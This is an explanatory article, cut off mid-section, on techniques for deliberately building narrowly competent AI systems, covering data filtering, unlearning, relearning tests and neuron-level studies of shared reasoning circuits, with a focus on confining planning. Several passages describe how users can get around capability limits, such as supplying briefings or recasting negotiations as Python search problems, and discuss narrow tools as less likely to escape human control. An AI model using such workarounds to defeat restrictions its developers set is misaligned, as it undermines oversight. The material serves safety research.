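# Techniques for deliberately building narrowly competent AI systems

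## What narrow competence is, and why planning is hard to confine

A narrowly competent AI system performs well in one domain and, by design, poorly outside it. A domain is a set of tasks that share subject matter, such as Python code, virology or chess. For example, a software company might want a model that can read a bug report, find the fault, write a patch and check that the patch works. The company might also want the model to be unable to plan a business negotiation, which involves deciding which concession to offer first and what to hold back, and predicting how the other side will answer. A leading language model can do both jobs with the same network.

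AI systems used to be narrow by default. In *Position* (2026), a paper on setting hard limits to what AI models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers once designed each system for a single objective, such as playing a game or forecasting the weather. The field then moved to foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the most competent system in any one domain is now a general one, and that the best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Most specialised models on offer are general models with some extra training. A developer who wants a model that can repair code but not negotiate therefore has to remove abilities from a general model, or prevent it from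 learning them in the first place.

### Three things "narrow" can mean

The code model might fail at negotiation because it lacks the necessary knowledge, since it was not trained on text about contracts, prices or what companies want. It might instead lack the skill, so that even with a full briefing on both parties it cannot work out what each offer would lead to. Or it might have both but no opportunity to use them, because it sits inside a coding tool that accepts only code and returns only patches.

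In ordinary use, nobody could tell these models apart. The differences appear when someone tries to get around their limits. A user can make up for missing knowledge in seconds by pasting a ten-page briefing into the prompt. If the model only lacks the occasion to use an ability, the user can even more easily supply one by taking the model out of the coding tool and asking it. Neither method makes up for a missing skill, which is also the hardest of the three limits to produce.

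Knowledge here means information about a subject that one person could write down and another could look up. Skill is the ability to use information, including information that is new to the model. A capability is the ability to perform a particular type of task, and it can depend on knowledge, skill or both. Naming a country's capital takes only knowledge, while winning an unfamiliar board game after reading the rules depends almost entirely on skill. The distinction matters for judging methods because evidence that a technique deletes facts about a topic does not show that it deletes an ability to reason.

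### Why planning is the hard case

Planning skill is the ability to choose a sequence of steps by what they will lead to, whatever the subject. Compare it with virology. What a model knows about viruses came mostly from documents about viruses, and a developer can search for those documents and, with effort, find most of them. Facts that go missing this way are also hard to rederive. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, explains why: the bulk of a field like biology, like the vocabulary of a language, is an accident of history, and no amount of cleverness recovers it from first principles. A system that has never seen a dictionary cannot guess whether the words should be Chinese or Klingon. (Drexler does warn that how much a capable system could infer from scraps of informal world knowledge may be extraordinarily hard to judge.)

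Planning has no distinct set of documents that a developer could remove, because many kinds of text involve it. A recipe breaks a meal into steps, a proof breaks a theorem into lemmas, and a detective novel follows someone who chooses each action for what it will reveal. This argument rests on what texts look like, not on a measurement of how much planning they contain. But if it is even roughly right, the forget set for planning (the data on which the finished system should do badly) includes most of the available text. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that controlling a capability through the training data requires the developer to identify almost every data point that gives rise to it. That is a big job even for virology, and it is hard to say what text would remain if a developer did it for planning.

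Planning is even harder to confine when the wanted domain requires it, as code repair does. Repairing code is a long task in which the model must reproduce the failure, list the possible causes, test the easiest ones first, change something, run the tests, and back out if they fail. A model that learns to do this well has practised planning thousands of times on code. A model with no planning skill would repair code poorly, so the company needs one whose planning works on code but fails on negotiations. Whether training can produce such a model depends on carry-over, which is improvement in an untrained domain caused by training in another. Carry-over depends on how far a network uses the same internal parts for both domains, and there is some evidence that domains do share them.

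Drexler briefly noted the difficulty in 2015. Near the end of the paper's appendix, Drexler writes that ways of matching means to ends form a continuum that "embraces both circuit design and strategic planning". The paper offers no experiment to support this, but Drexler gives it as the reason a system built exactly to the paper's safety template could still carry unacceptable risks. Elsewhere, the paper argues that shrinking a system tends to remove specific plans for acting in the world, since such plans consist largely of contingent facts. That seems right, but the ability to make new plans looks more like logic or mathematics, which Drexler expects even the most compact general learner to retain.

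Planning may be possible to confine in some domains. Michaud and colleagues note that a self-driving car does not need training on a broad corpus of text. A car trained without text can plan its path through traffic, but it cannot be asked to negotiate a merger because it does not understand language. Code and commerce overlap much more, because programmers write bug reports and comments in the same English that lawyers use, and a coding model has to read that English to do its job.

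### Efficiency, safety and Drexler's specialists

People want narrow systems for efficiency and safety. A coding assistant stores a great deal of knowledge it will never need, and a smaller network would cost less to run. Michaud and colleagues also hope that narrow systems will be safer. Such systems may know less that is useful for building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and they may be easier to understand and verify. Because acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, a collection of narrow tools may also be less likely to escape human control.

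These reasons require different kinds of narrowness. A buyer who cares about running costs does not mind whether the model can negotiate, as long as that ability does not raise the bill. People worried about weapons are largely, though not wholly, worried about what the model knows. People worried about autonomy want the model to lack certain skills, and planning is surely among the first of these.

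Drexler's 2015 paper is an early statement of the safety case. It supposes that AI systems can already build better AI systems without limit, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees their use, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling them. Drexler suggests having such a system write the smallest successor that can still learn, rather than a smarter one. More formally, the goal is to find, among all systems that perform adequately on a broad set of tests after studying suitable material, the one with the minimum description length (the "MDL" of the title), which is roughly the shortest complete specification. Facts take up a lot of room and are easy to teach later, so selecting for compactness removes them.

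That leaves a nearly empty learner. Developers teach copies of it from separate, audited curricula, so that one becomes a theorem prover and another designs hypersonic aircraft while knowing nothing about politics. A second round of compression can then remove whatever a specialist does not need for its task, including the ability to keep learning. Restarting it from a saved copy before each task stops it from carrying information from one task to the next. Drexler calls the compression step "distillation", a word that machine learning researchers now mostly use for training one model to imitate another.

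Of the three meanings of narrow competence, this proposal aims for missing knowledge. It deliberately keeps general learning ability, because that ability makes the specialists good. The second compression could also remove skills, but only those the task doesn't use, and code repair uses planning.

Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a growing set of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One of the services develops new ones, so the set can keep expanding to cover whatever people ask for without any single system having to be a general agent. The standard example is translation, where the system takes in text, outputs a translation, and is finished. Keeping the system ignorant matters much less in this version. A translator gets better by knowing chemistry and history, and Drexler sees no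 harm in that knowledge while the task stays narrow.

In the 2019 report, Drexler also argues that developers who optimise an AI system hard for one task, while penalising its use of resources, will remove abilities that the task does not require. Optimising a physical machine for one job has a similar effect, which is why a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. An efficient translation system, likewise, "will never plan a vehicle path".

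The argument works only if the unwanted ability uses resources of its own, as passenger seats add weight. If the planning that finds a bug and the planning that wins a negotiation run on the same parts of the network, removing the second saves nothing, so developers trying to cut costs have no reason to remove it. Unlike the system in Drexler's example, a general language model can both translate a letter and suggest a driving route. Such models show that one network can translate well and plan routes at a cost developers accept. They don't quite refute the claim, because nobody trained them for one bounded task under a strict resource budget.

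### The objection from general agents

Critics reply that narrow systems will not last, because general agents will beat specialists in the market and anyone can assemble specialists into a general agent.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case for the competitive half of the argument. A tool AI answers questions and leaves the acting to people, while an agent AI acts for itself. The essay argues that agents have advantages in both speed and intelligence. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time that each trading decision takes, then infinitely fast software can at most double the pace, and a rival who removes the supervisor wins. Supervisors may also stop being useful. In chess matches that pair people with programs, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007. Choosing which examples to study, or how long to think about a hard one,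 is a kind of action, so a system that learns to act well can also learn better. An agent can also always decline to act, so with enough data it should do no worse than a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI, adds that laboratories are building agents because their users want them.

All this compares agents with tools, but a specialist can also be an agent. For example, a system that edits files and runs tests unsupervised until it fixes a bug works in one domain but acts on its own. If the essay is right, competition will push specialists to carry out long tasks, and therefore to plan. The case for generality itself rests on the cost of training. Training a large general model is enormously expensive, but developers pay for it once and can then adapt it cheaply to many tasks, whereas training a separate model from scratch for each task incurs the full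 cost every time. We would therefore expect most specialists to be adapted generalists, as they are in the market that Michaud and colleagues describe.

Drexler largely agrees with the critics about assembly. The 2015 paper says that safe components can make up a risky system, and that its techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. It also lists breaking a task into subtasks as a specialty, and this is the component somebody would need to turn a set of specialists into an agent. The 2019 report says that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, that services make such agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it.

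Drexler disputes that there is much to gain by building a general agent. People pay for results, and no single result calls for every competence at once. When a new need arises, a service that develops other services can meet it. Drexler argues that a general agent would still have to divide its labour between unrelated tasks such as organic chemistry and financial management, and that packing these into one opaque system only makes the parts harder to test. In one translation network Drexler cites, a managing component passed sentence fragments to thousands of small sub-networks, which came to specialise without being instructed to. Drexler grants that the need for speed will favour handing over control in trading or missile defence. But long-range strategy moves slowly, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer a person excellent options. If dangerous agents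 do appear, the world will already have powerful services for defending itself.

This is a fair answer to the claim that everyone must build one all-purpose agent, but it helps much less with confining planning. Drexler's own model of a planning service is an engineering system in which one component talks to the customer, another writes the specification, and others propose designs and score them. The system plans very well. Its safety is supposed to come from bounded objectives and from people choosing among the designs, not from the planner being bad at other subjects. If a developer makes every component by adapting the same general model, each is narrow only because it isn't given other tasks.

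### The machinery

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most current ones are transformers. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads move information between the pieces, and then a bank of neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern, transforms the result. Nobody assigns a neuron to a subject, and single neurons often respond to unrelated inputs, as Michaud and colleagues note. This is one sign of entanglement, which means that two capabilities use the same parts of a network, so an attempt to remove one either damages both or leaves both intact.

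Training starts from a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the network's predictions are poor. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In its simplest form, training repeats one small step a great many times:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge general collection, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on chosen material. The two main kinds are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and the successful ones are rewarded. RL on long tasks is close to direct practice at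 planning, because the reward depends on the outcome of a whole series of steps.

Developers can try to narrow a model at several points along this path. Data filtering removes unwanted material from the data before training. Gradient routing controls which training examples can change which parts of the network, so that a developer can later ablate a part, meaning switch it off or delete it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, and a developer who wants a specialist can restrict those outputs to one domain. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network to make it smaller.

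Ordinary fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse requests. Siddiqui and colleagues class this as suppressing a capability rather than removing it, because a determined user can often get the behaviour back. For example, a code model that has learned to answer "I only help with software" still has whatever negotiating skill it had before. Filtering and some kinds of unlearning are meant to remove the capability itself, although the same paper cites evidence that unlearned material can leave traces and later return.

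## Setting the boundary: what to keep, what to exclude and how to score it

A company that wants a model that can code but not negotiate has to assemble two datasets before it trains anything. The retain set covers what the model should do well, and the forget set covers what it should be unable to do. Bug reports, patches and test logs would go into the retain set, and transcripts of business deals into the forget set. The company also has to hold back samples of both to score the model on text it has not trained on.

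Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train one network that can serve several such specifications, and their notation is handy even for a builder who wants a single model. They call a collection of capabilities a capability profile. Suppose there are $N$ datasets. Dataset 1 is the core data, the general text that every version of the model learns from, and each of the others stands for one further capability. A profile $S$ lists the numbers of the datasets that the model should handle, and it always includes 1. The retain set $\mathcal{R}$ and the forget set $\mathcal{F}$ then follow:

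$$\mathcal{R} = S \setminus \{1\}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = \{2, \dots, N\} \setminus S$$

In the main experiment, the core data consisted of web text, general scientific papers and code in languages other than Lisp. The four optional datasets covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, and each could be included or left out, which allows 16 profiles. If the core had no general papers, a model trained without the virology data might do badly on virology papers because its training included no abstracts or citations, and its score would not separate unfamiliarity with the format from lack of knowledge about virology.

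The notation assumes that each capability has a dataset of its own. That works well for Lisp.

### Medicine when biology is out

Most forget sets are closely related to material that the builder wants to keep. An article about antibiotics, for example, is medicine, but it also teaches some biology. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect of keeping or dropping such material by training small models on English Wikipedia. A classifier gave each article a single topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

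Shilov and colleagues report the damage from filtering as a compute penalty, meaning how much less training an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. On biology the penalty was 95% with the weak filter and 96% with the strict one. On the neighbouring subjects it was 7% and 67%. The strict filter's extra point on biology takes what remains from 5% to 4%, which is a fifth less, but it also removed most of the model's medicine and chemistry. A builder whose users include doctors should therefore choose the weak filter. One who needs only history and geography can use the strict one, because general subjects improved under both filters, as the fixed training budget went to more text about them.

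Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead exclude medicine and keep biology, and they use the loss on biology papers to check whether the filter removes too much. Their classifier estimates the probability that each token is medical. It uses the context on both sides of the token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The builder then picks the probability threshold above which tokens are filtered out. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and those that reduced performance on medicine more also reduced performance on biology more. For most experiments they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which gives equal weight to catching medical tokens and to sparing the others. A builder who considers one of these errors worse than the other should choose a different threshold.

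It helps to decide how much damage is acceptable before seeing any results. Kaleem (2026) set such limits in advance in *Compared to What?*, a study of unlearning. A model counted as successful only if it answered at most 15% of the forget questions correctly, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the retained ones, and had a perplexity (average uncertainty about the next token) on ordinary sentences of at most 1.2 times the original. Several runs never met all three conditions. Kaleem later relaxed the perplexity limit for two methods and separately reported the model that qualified as a result. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of target, retained data, recovery test and way of combining scores can each change how methods compare. A builder who makes these choices after seeing the results can therefore make them in a way that favours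 a preferred method.

### The compute ratio

Raw loss is an awkward unit for such limits. As Shilov and colleagues point out, cutting a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than cutting it from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. Their baseline is an ordinary model that has trained on everything, and the compute ratio of a tested model on dataset $i$ is

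$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{T_i(\ell_{\text{tested}})}{T_i(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

The two values of $\ell$ are the models' final losses on held-out text from that dataset, and $T_i(\ell)$ is the training step at which the baseline's loss on that text fell to $\ell$.

In an invented example, a baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.16 on negotiation transcripts. The tested model, which was trained without such transcripts, has a loss of 3.33. The baseline reached that loss at step 60,000, so the ratio is 60,000/100,000, or 0.60. A loss only 5% higher corresponds to 40% less training. If the tested model's loss were 4.27, which the baseline reached at step 5,000, the ratio would be 0.05.

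To find $T_i$, Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training, fit the curve below for its loss $L_i$ after $s$ steps, and read the curve backwards:

$$L_i(s) = A_i\,(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

(The invented losses come from $A = 10$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.) The formula has no lower limit on the loss, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1. Ideally a model would score at least 1 on everything in its profile and 0 on everything else.

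Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty is roughly one minus this ratio. They estimate it from baselines of several sizes, each trained to completion, whereas Roland and colleagues estimate theirs from a baseline of a single size partway through training. A large model stopped early and a small one trained to completion can have different losses for the same compute, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

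Scores on excluded domains rarely get close to 0, because general text teaches part of every domain. Roland and colleagues show this with a sentence about latent herpes infection. Removing virology raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely changed it on the grammar, which also counts towards the score. In their experiments with children's stories, models that had never seen a category still scored about 0.78 on it. They suspect that such scores are lower for larger models because more of what a large baseline learns about a domain is specific to that domain. The target should therefore be the score of a model that never saw the forget set.

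The ratio also cannot separate knowledge from skill. A model might score 0.60 on negotiation transcripts only because it assigns a low probability to the word "indemnity", so the score does not show that it negotiates 60% as well.

### Removed or only hidden

A model that fails every question in the forget set may have lost the capability or only stopped showing it. Kaleem tested whether ordinary questions can distinguish these cases by building models whose contents were known in advance. One model learned the birth cities of a group of invented people. Another, the "absent" model, had the same training without 48 of those people. Kaleem made a third, "suppressed" model by training the first to stop giving those 48 answers while its lower layers were frozen, so that anything stored in those layers stayed there.

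The suppressed and absent models answered almost identically. Their answers distinguished them with a score of only 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, even when the questions were reworded. Kaleem then briefly retrained the models on half of the missing people and asked about the other half. The retraining contained nothing about that second half, so better answers about it suggest that the facts were already in the network. The score rose to between 0.65 and 0.80, which makes the test useful but far from certain.

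A relearning test retrains a model for a short, fixed amount to show whether a removed capability comes back quickly. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues retrain a copy of each model on 512 sequences from each excluded domain, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the baseline's training data from that domain. They then recompute the ratio from the copy's best loss. Using the same sample for every model makes the results comparable, but an attacker with more data would get further, even with a model that had never been trained on the domain.

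Quick recovery can mislead as well, because models that never had a capability sometimes learn it very fast. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any training signal for replies to check, then supplied it. At their most advanced, these models reached the target with less than 1% of the tokens that a fresh model needed (3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up that included none of the withheld material). Anyone who tested only such a model would probably have concluded that the skill was already present but hidden. Models that had learned the skill and then lost it were faster still. From the same starting score, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens, depending on how the others had lost the skill. A relearning test therefore needs a never-taught model for comparison, one that is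 about equally good at everything else.

Comparison with a model that was never taught the material matters even more for planning than for facts. Kaleem's split into halves works for facts because knowing one stranger's birth city doesn't help a model guess another's. But practice on half of a set of negotiation problems should help with the other half whether or not the model could already negotiate. Without the comparison, improvement on the second half could come from a hidden skill or a newly learned one.

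### When a high loss misleads

Loss is an average, so a few terrible predictions can dominate it. If the invented baseline has a loss of 3.16 on each of 100 tokens, raising the loss to 40 on just three of them increases the average to 4.27. That gives a compute ratio of 0.05, even though the model's predictions are unchanged on 97% of the text.

Ablation can cause this kind of damage, because it can leave some words with probabilities worse than random guessing. Shilov and colleagues correct for it by calibrating each model after training. They add one adjustable number to the output for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and train only those numbers, minimising the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss. The large weight prevents the correction from improving the forget score at the expense of the retained subjects. This calibration repairs a model that has only lowered the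 probability of certain words everywhere. They also plot each token's loss to see whether the whole distribution has moved or only a few extreme values. The builder should also check which tokens' losses rose. In the herpes sentence, targeted removal should raise the loss only on the virology terms.

Forget loss can also be too high for ignorance to explain. Kaleem's smaller absent model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 chance in 8,000. The two suppressed versions gave −28 and −46, both less than one in a trillion. A model that never learned where somebody was born should not rank the right city so far below the wrong ones, so forget loss above the never-taught level is a warning sign of suppression.

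General damage is easier to spot if someone tests for it. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own module and has no shared core module. It scored 0.26 on the excluded story categories, far below the 0.78 of models that had never seen them, and rose only to 0.30 after retraining. On those two numbers it was the best method in the comparison, but it also scored only 0.25 on the core data and 0.18 on the categories it should have kept. To account for milder damage, Shilov and colleagues compare their model with filtered models from earlier in training that are equally good at general subjects, then run the relearning test on each.

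### A forget set for planning

The company is worried about a skill, negotiation, which may survive even if the related topics are left out of training. Suppose the company excludes text about negotiation, contracts, sales and diplomacy. The resulting model would predict negotiation transcripts poorly, and its compute ratio would look good. But it would still have learned to plan from code repair, so it might handle a deal quite well with a briefing in the prompt. It might also fail, and the company couldn't tell which from the topic score.

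Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for tokens that carry medical knowledge, as a stand-in for tokens that make a model better at medicine. They acknowledge that some influential text contains no such knowledge. The stand-in seems to work for medicine, but it is hard to say what the classifier should look for in the case of planning. The record of a chess game, for example, lists only the moves, though a good player chose each one for what it would lead to. Siddiqui and colleagues describe tracing a capability to particular data as an open research problem, and they add that success at unlearning a behaviour is difficult even to define.

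Chess offers something close to a real forget set for a skill, because a program can find every position in which a king is in check. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training. Their main loss was the rule that a player must respond to a check. A related model, which was given replies to checks as input but not trained to predict them, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model. This looks like the loss of something close to knowledge, while the judgement of which move is good largely survived.

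Some of what survived came from neighbouring positions. Marosi and Antal also withheld the training signal for positions outside check in which a careless move would expose the king. Their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed then fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% for random removals. But practice at answering checks by knights, which no piece can block, did not transfer to positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A forget set for planning might therefore not need to include every kind of plan, but nobody has shown which kinds it could omit.

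It would certainly need explicit plans, such as campaign strategies, project schedules and negotiations in which people explain their offers. It would also need choices without explanations, such as game records, auction bids and the minutes of meetings. It would probably need accounts of cause and effect too, including much of history and engineering, since predicting the result of an action is a large part of choosing one. Debugging sessions would also belong in it, but the company has already put those in its retain set.

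So the company has to narrow the target to planning outside code, which makes whole documents too coarse a unit to keep or exclude. A transcript of a sale contains facts that the model may need (invoicing software has to handle discounts) alongside choices that it should not learn to make. The company could copy the chess experiment by keeping the text and withholding the training signal only where a negotiator decides what to offer. A short program can find the equivalent points in chess, but somebody would have to go through prose sentence by sentence and judge whether each offer came from foresight, habit or politeness. The model would also still learn to plan from the debugging sessions. Writing a sample of planning tasks for scoring is a smaller job, because the sample only has to detect the skill, not cover every place where a model could have learned it.

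## What different kinds of reasoning share inside a language model

Sorting deal transcripts sentence by sentence is worth doing only if a network can keep planning in commerce separate from planning in code. At the end of their paper on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues describe two ways a general model might work internally. It may have learned many circuits (sets of connected parts of the network that together carry out one calculation), each specific to one task, and seem general because the circuits are so varied. Or it may apply "a single unified algorithm" to everything it does.

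If the first picture is right, the company can find the circuits its model uses to repair code and copy them into a smaller network, which would repair code just as well but be unable to negotiate. If the second is right, the same algorithm finds both the bug and the opening offer, so the company can't separate the two skills, and damaging one damages the other. It can only withhold knowledge of deals or the opportunity to make them. Michaud and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that narrow systems as strong as general ones could then be hard to create.

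A real model could fall anywhere between these extremes. It might have one circuit for each broad kind of reasoning, in which case code repair and negotiation would share a circuit only if they were the same kind. Entanglement complicates this further because networks tend to spread each feature over many neurons, as Michaud and colleagues point out.

### Four groups of tasks

The best evidence for separate circuits comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the neurons that six models of 24 to 123 billion weights use for 46 short tasks. The paper grouped the tasks following neuroscience, which finds largely separate brain networks for language, formal problems, physical objects and other people's minds. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing "is" or "are" to fit a noun. Twenty tested formal reasoning,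 such as adding two numbers or giving the output of a few lines of Python. Nine tested everyday physics, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested understanding of people, such as how somebody feels after losing a competition.

Han and colleagues found each task's neurons with a form of patching. For any given input, every neuron produces a number, its activation. Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another run and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a model correctly adds 86 and 15, and copying in one neuron's activation from the sum 86 + 16 pushes the answer from 101 towards 102. That neuron must help to carry the difference between the two sums. The changed answer proves that the neuron matters for this pair of inputs, though not what it calculates. These models have more than a million neurons each, too many to patch one at a time, so Han and colleagues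 estimated all the effects at once from the gradient:

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the original or the altered problem, and $M$ measures how strongly the model favors the right answer over the answer to the altered problem. A neuron gets a high score $a_i$ only if its activation differs between the two problems and the model's answer depends on that difference.

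They listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons, depending on the model. To compare two lists, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. They then ablated the neurons on one task's list and tested the model on a different task. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on those neurons. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may not need them, or other neurons may have compensated.

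| Group | Neuron overlap within the group | Neuron overlap with other groups | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the group | Accuracy lost in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap averaged 12.9% within groups and 3.0% between them. Language separates very cleanly, but physical and social reasoning separate less cleanly. For social reasoning, the difference in lost accuracy falls just short of statistical significance.

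Han and colleagues tested whether shared vocabulary could produce such groups, since questions about people all mention people. They used GPT-2, a small older model that handles the grammar tasks but fails the reasoning ones. With the same text as input, the model's neurons divided only into language and everything else. The finer groups seem to appear only in models that can do the reasoning.

Han and colleagues suggest that training separates these calculations because mixing them causes interference, where an update that improves one disturbs another. That is plausible for grammar and buoyancy. But the explanation doesn't apply to tasks that benefit from the same calculation, and planning a repair and planning a deal may well be such tasks.

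The ablation figures also overstate what a builder could achieve by deleting neurons. In the main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with those from the altered problem, which actively pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also set the neurons to zero, which has the same effect as deleting them. Accuracy on other formal tasks then fell by only 6.2%, compared with 32.9% for the misleading activations.

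Ablating more neurons does more damage both within groups and outside them. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% in the same model, again using misleading activations, the loss rose from 18.3% to 43.0% within groups and from 2.0% to 16.6% outside them. Across all six models, the top 5% lists overlapped by 14.1% within groups and 10.2% between them. Even the 3.0% overlap between the top 0.1% lists is about 60 times what two random lists of that length would share.

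A single example is more encouraging. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car after setting the top 5% of either the language neurons or the physics neurons to zero. The model gave correct physics in faulty grammar without the language neurons, and wrong physics in good English without the physics neurons.

### Code sits with arithmetic and logic

The company wants a model that can repair code but not negotiate. Code falls in the formal group, where it shares neurons with arithmetic and logic. Negotiating well takes some sense of what the other side wants and what would offend them, and the neurons for judging people are mostly different ones. A model that repairs code but misreads people therefore seems a more realistic target than one that repairs code but cannot plan. The evidence for this is thin, though, because ablating social neurons impaired social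 reasoning less than ablating the other groups' neurons impaired theirs.

The rest of negotiation consists of working out consequences. For example, a seller might reason that if they offer a 5% discount, the buyer will accept a two-year contract, and that the longer contract is worth more than the discount costs. This takes a chain of conditionals and some arithmetic, and a model learns to handle both when it learns to trace bugs. The company cannot delete the neurons for conditionals and arithmetic, because code repair needs them too. A user could even make up for some of the model's missing social sense by describing in the prompt how the other side tends to react, so that the model can reason logically from that description.

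On balance, the formal group looks like bad news for building narrow systems, though it leaves room for finer divisions. An overlap of 14.2% means that two lists of equal length share about a quarter of their neurons, so about three quarters of the neurons that matter most for a typical formal task are missing from another formal task's list.

The other qualification is that none of the 46 tasks involves planning. Each has one short answer, and Han and colleagues scored the neurons just before the model gives it. No task requires the model to choose a step based on what it will lead to. If planning tasks were included, they might join the formal group, split by subject or form their own group. Evidence from the human brain suggests a guess that they would join the formal group, because the network people use for mathematics and code also provides general control over many kinds of demanding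 task.

### The same reasoning in prose, notation and code

Programmers fix bugs in code, while negotiators work mostly in prose. If a network's reasoning depended on the format, it would handle debugging and negotiation separately even if both used the same logic.

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested this on five models of 1.6 to 8 billion weights. They wrote out 18 patterns of reasoning, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They first trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something about the text from a model's activations, in this case which pattern it contains. They trained each probe on one format and tested it on another. Depending on the model, the probes identified the right pattern 33% to 60% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This shows that the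 activations contain information about the pattern in a form partly common to the formats, but not that the model uses it.

To test whether a model uses what different formats share, Yuan and Su used patching. They replaced the model's activations at the end of a text with those from the same reasoning pattern in another format, then counted how many of its ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they patched from English to mathematics, 65% to 73% stayed the same, compared with only 16% to 22% from English to Python. Yuan and Su infer that the main divide is between describing a piece of reasoning and giving a procedure for it.

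This would suit the company very well, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Patching from English to Chinese kept only 27% to 50%, although both are descriptions, so the measure must partly reflect which tokens are common in each format. Each text also included its own conclusion, so the models only had to recognise a pattern of reasoning, not carry it out.

Yuan and Su also tried to isolate what the formats share. In these models, a layer's output for one token is a list of 1,600 to 4,096 numbers, and a direction is a fixed way of changing those numbers together. They averaged the activations for each pattern over all six formats and kept the ten directions along which the averages differed most. Swapping only those ten between formats preserved 90% to 96% of the most likely tokens. This is weak evidence on its own, because the swap is so small that swapping ten random directions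 preserved about 99%. A more informative comparison is with the ten directions along which the activations vary most overall, which preserved 60% to 74%. The ten shared directions seem compatible across formats, and the probes worked better on them than on the full list, but they may encode little more than which pattern is present.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also compared formats, but its models had to work out the answers. It tested 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. The study then used the same kind of patching as Han and colleagues to find the top 1% of neurons for each format. The neurons for digits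 overlapped by 14.5% with those for English, 7.8% with those for Spanish and 6.9% with those for Italian, so the three languages ranked in the same order by overlap as by score. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English.

The pattern also held for individual problems. When a model barely used its digit neurons on a sum written in words, it almost always got the sum wrong, but when it used them, it was more likely to succeed, though it could still fail. This suggests that the models have one arithmetic circuit that some formats often fail to activate, and no good substitute for it.

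This is an unintended kind of confinement, and a user can easily get around it by typing the sum in digits. A planning skill that worked only on code would have the same weakness if a user could restate a negotiation as a search problem in Python, with offers as moves and a score for each outcome. Restating the problem takes more effort than typing digits, but programmers do this whenever they model a market or a game.

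The method could be useful to the company whatever the answer is. The company could find the neurons its model uses to plan repairs and measure how much the model uses them on negotiation tasks, without knowing the right answers to those tasks. Judging by the arithmetic results, low use would be good evidence that the model will fail, and high use would be weaker evidence that it will succeed. De Varda and colleagues say they can tell which neurons two formats share but not which procedure those neurons carry out.

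### A switch or the skill itself

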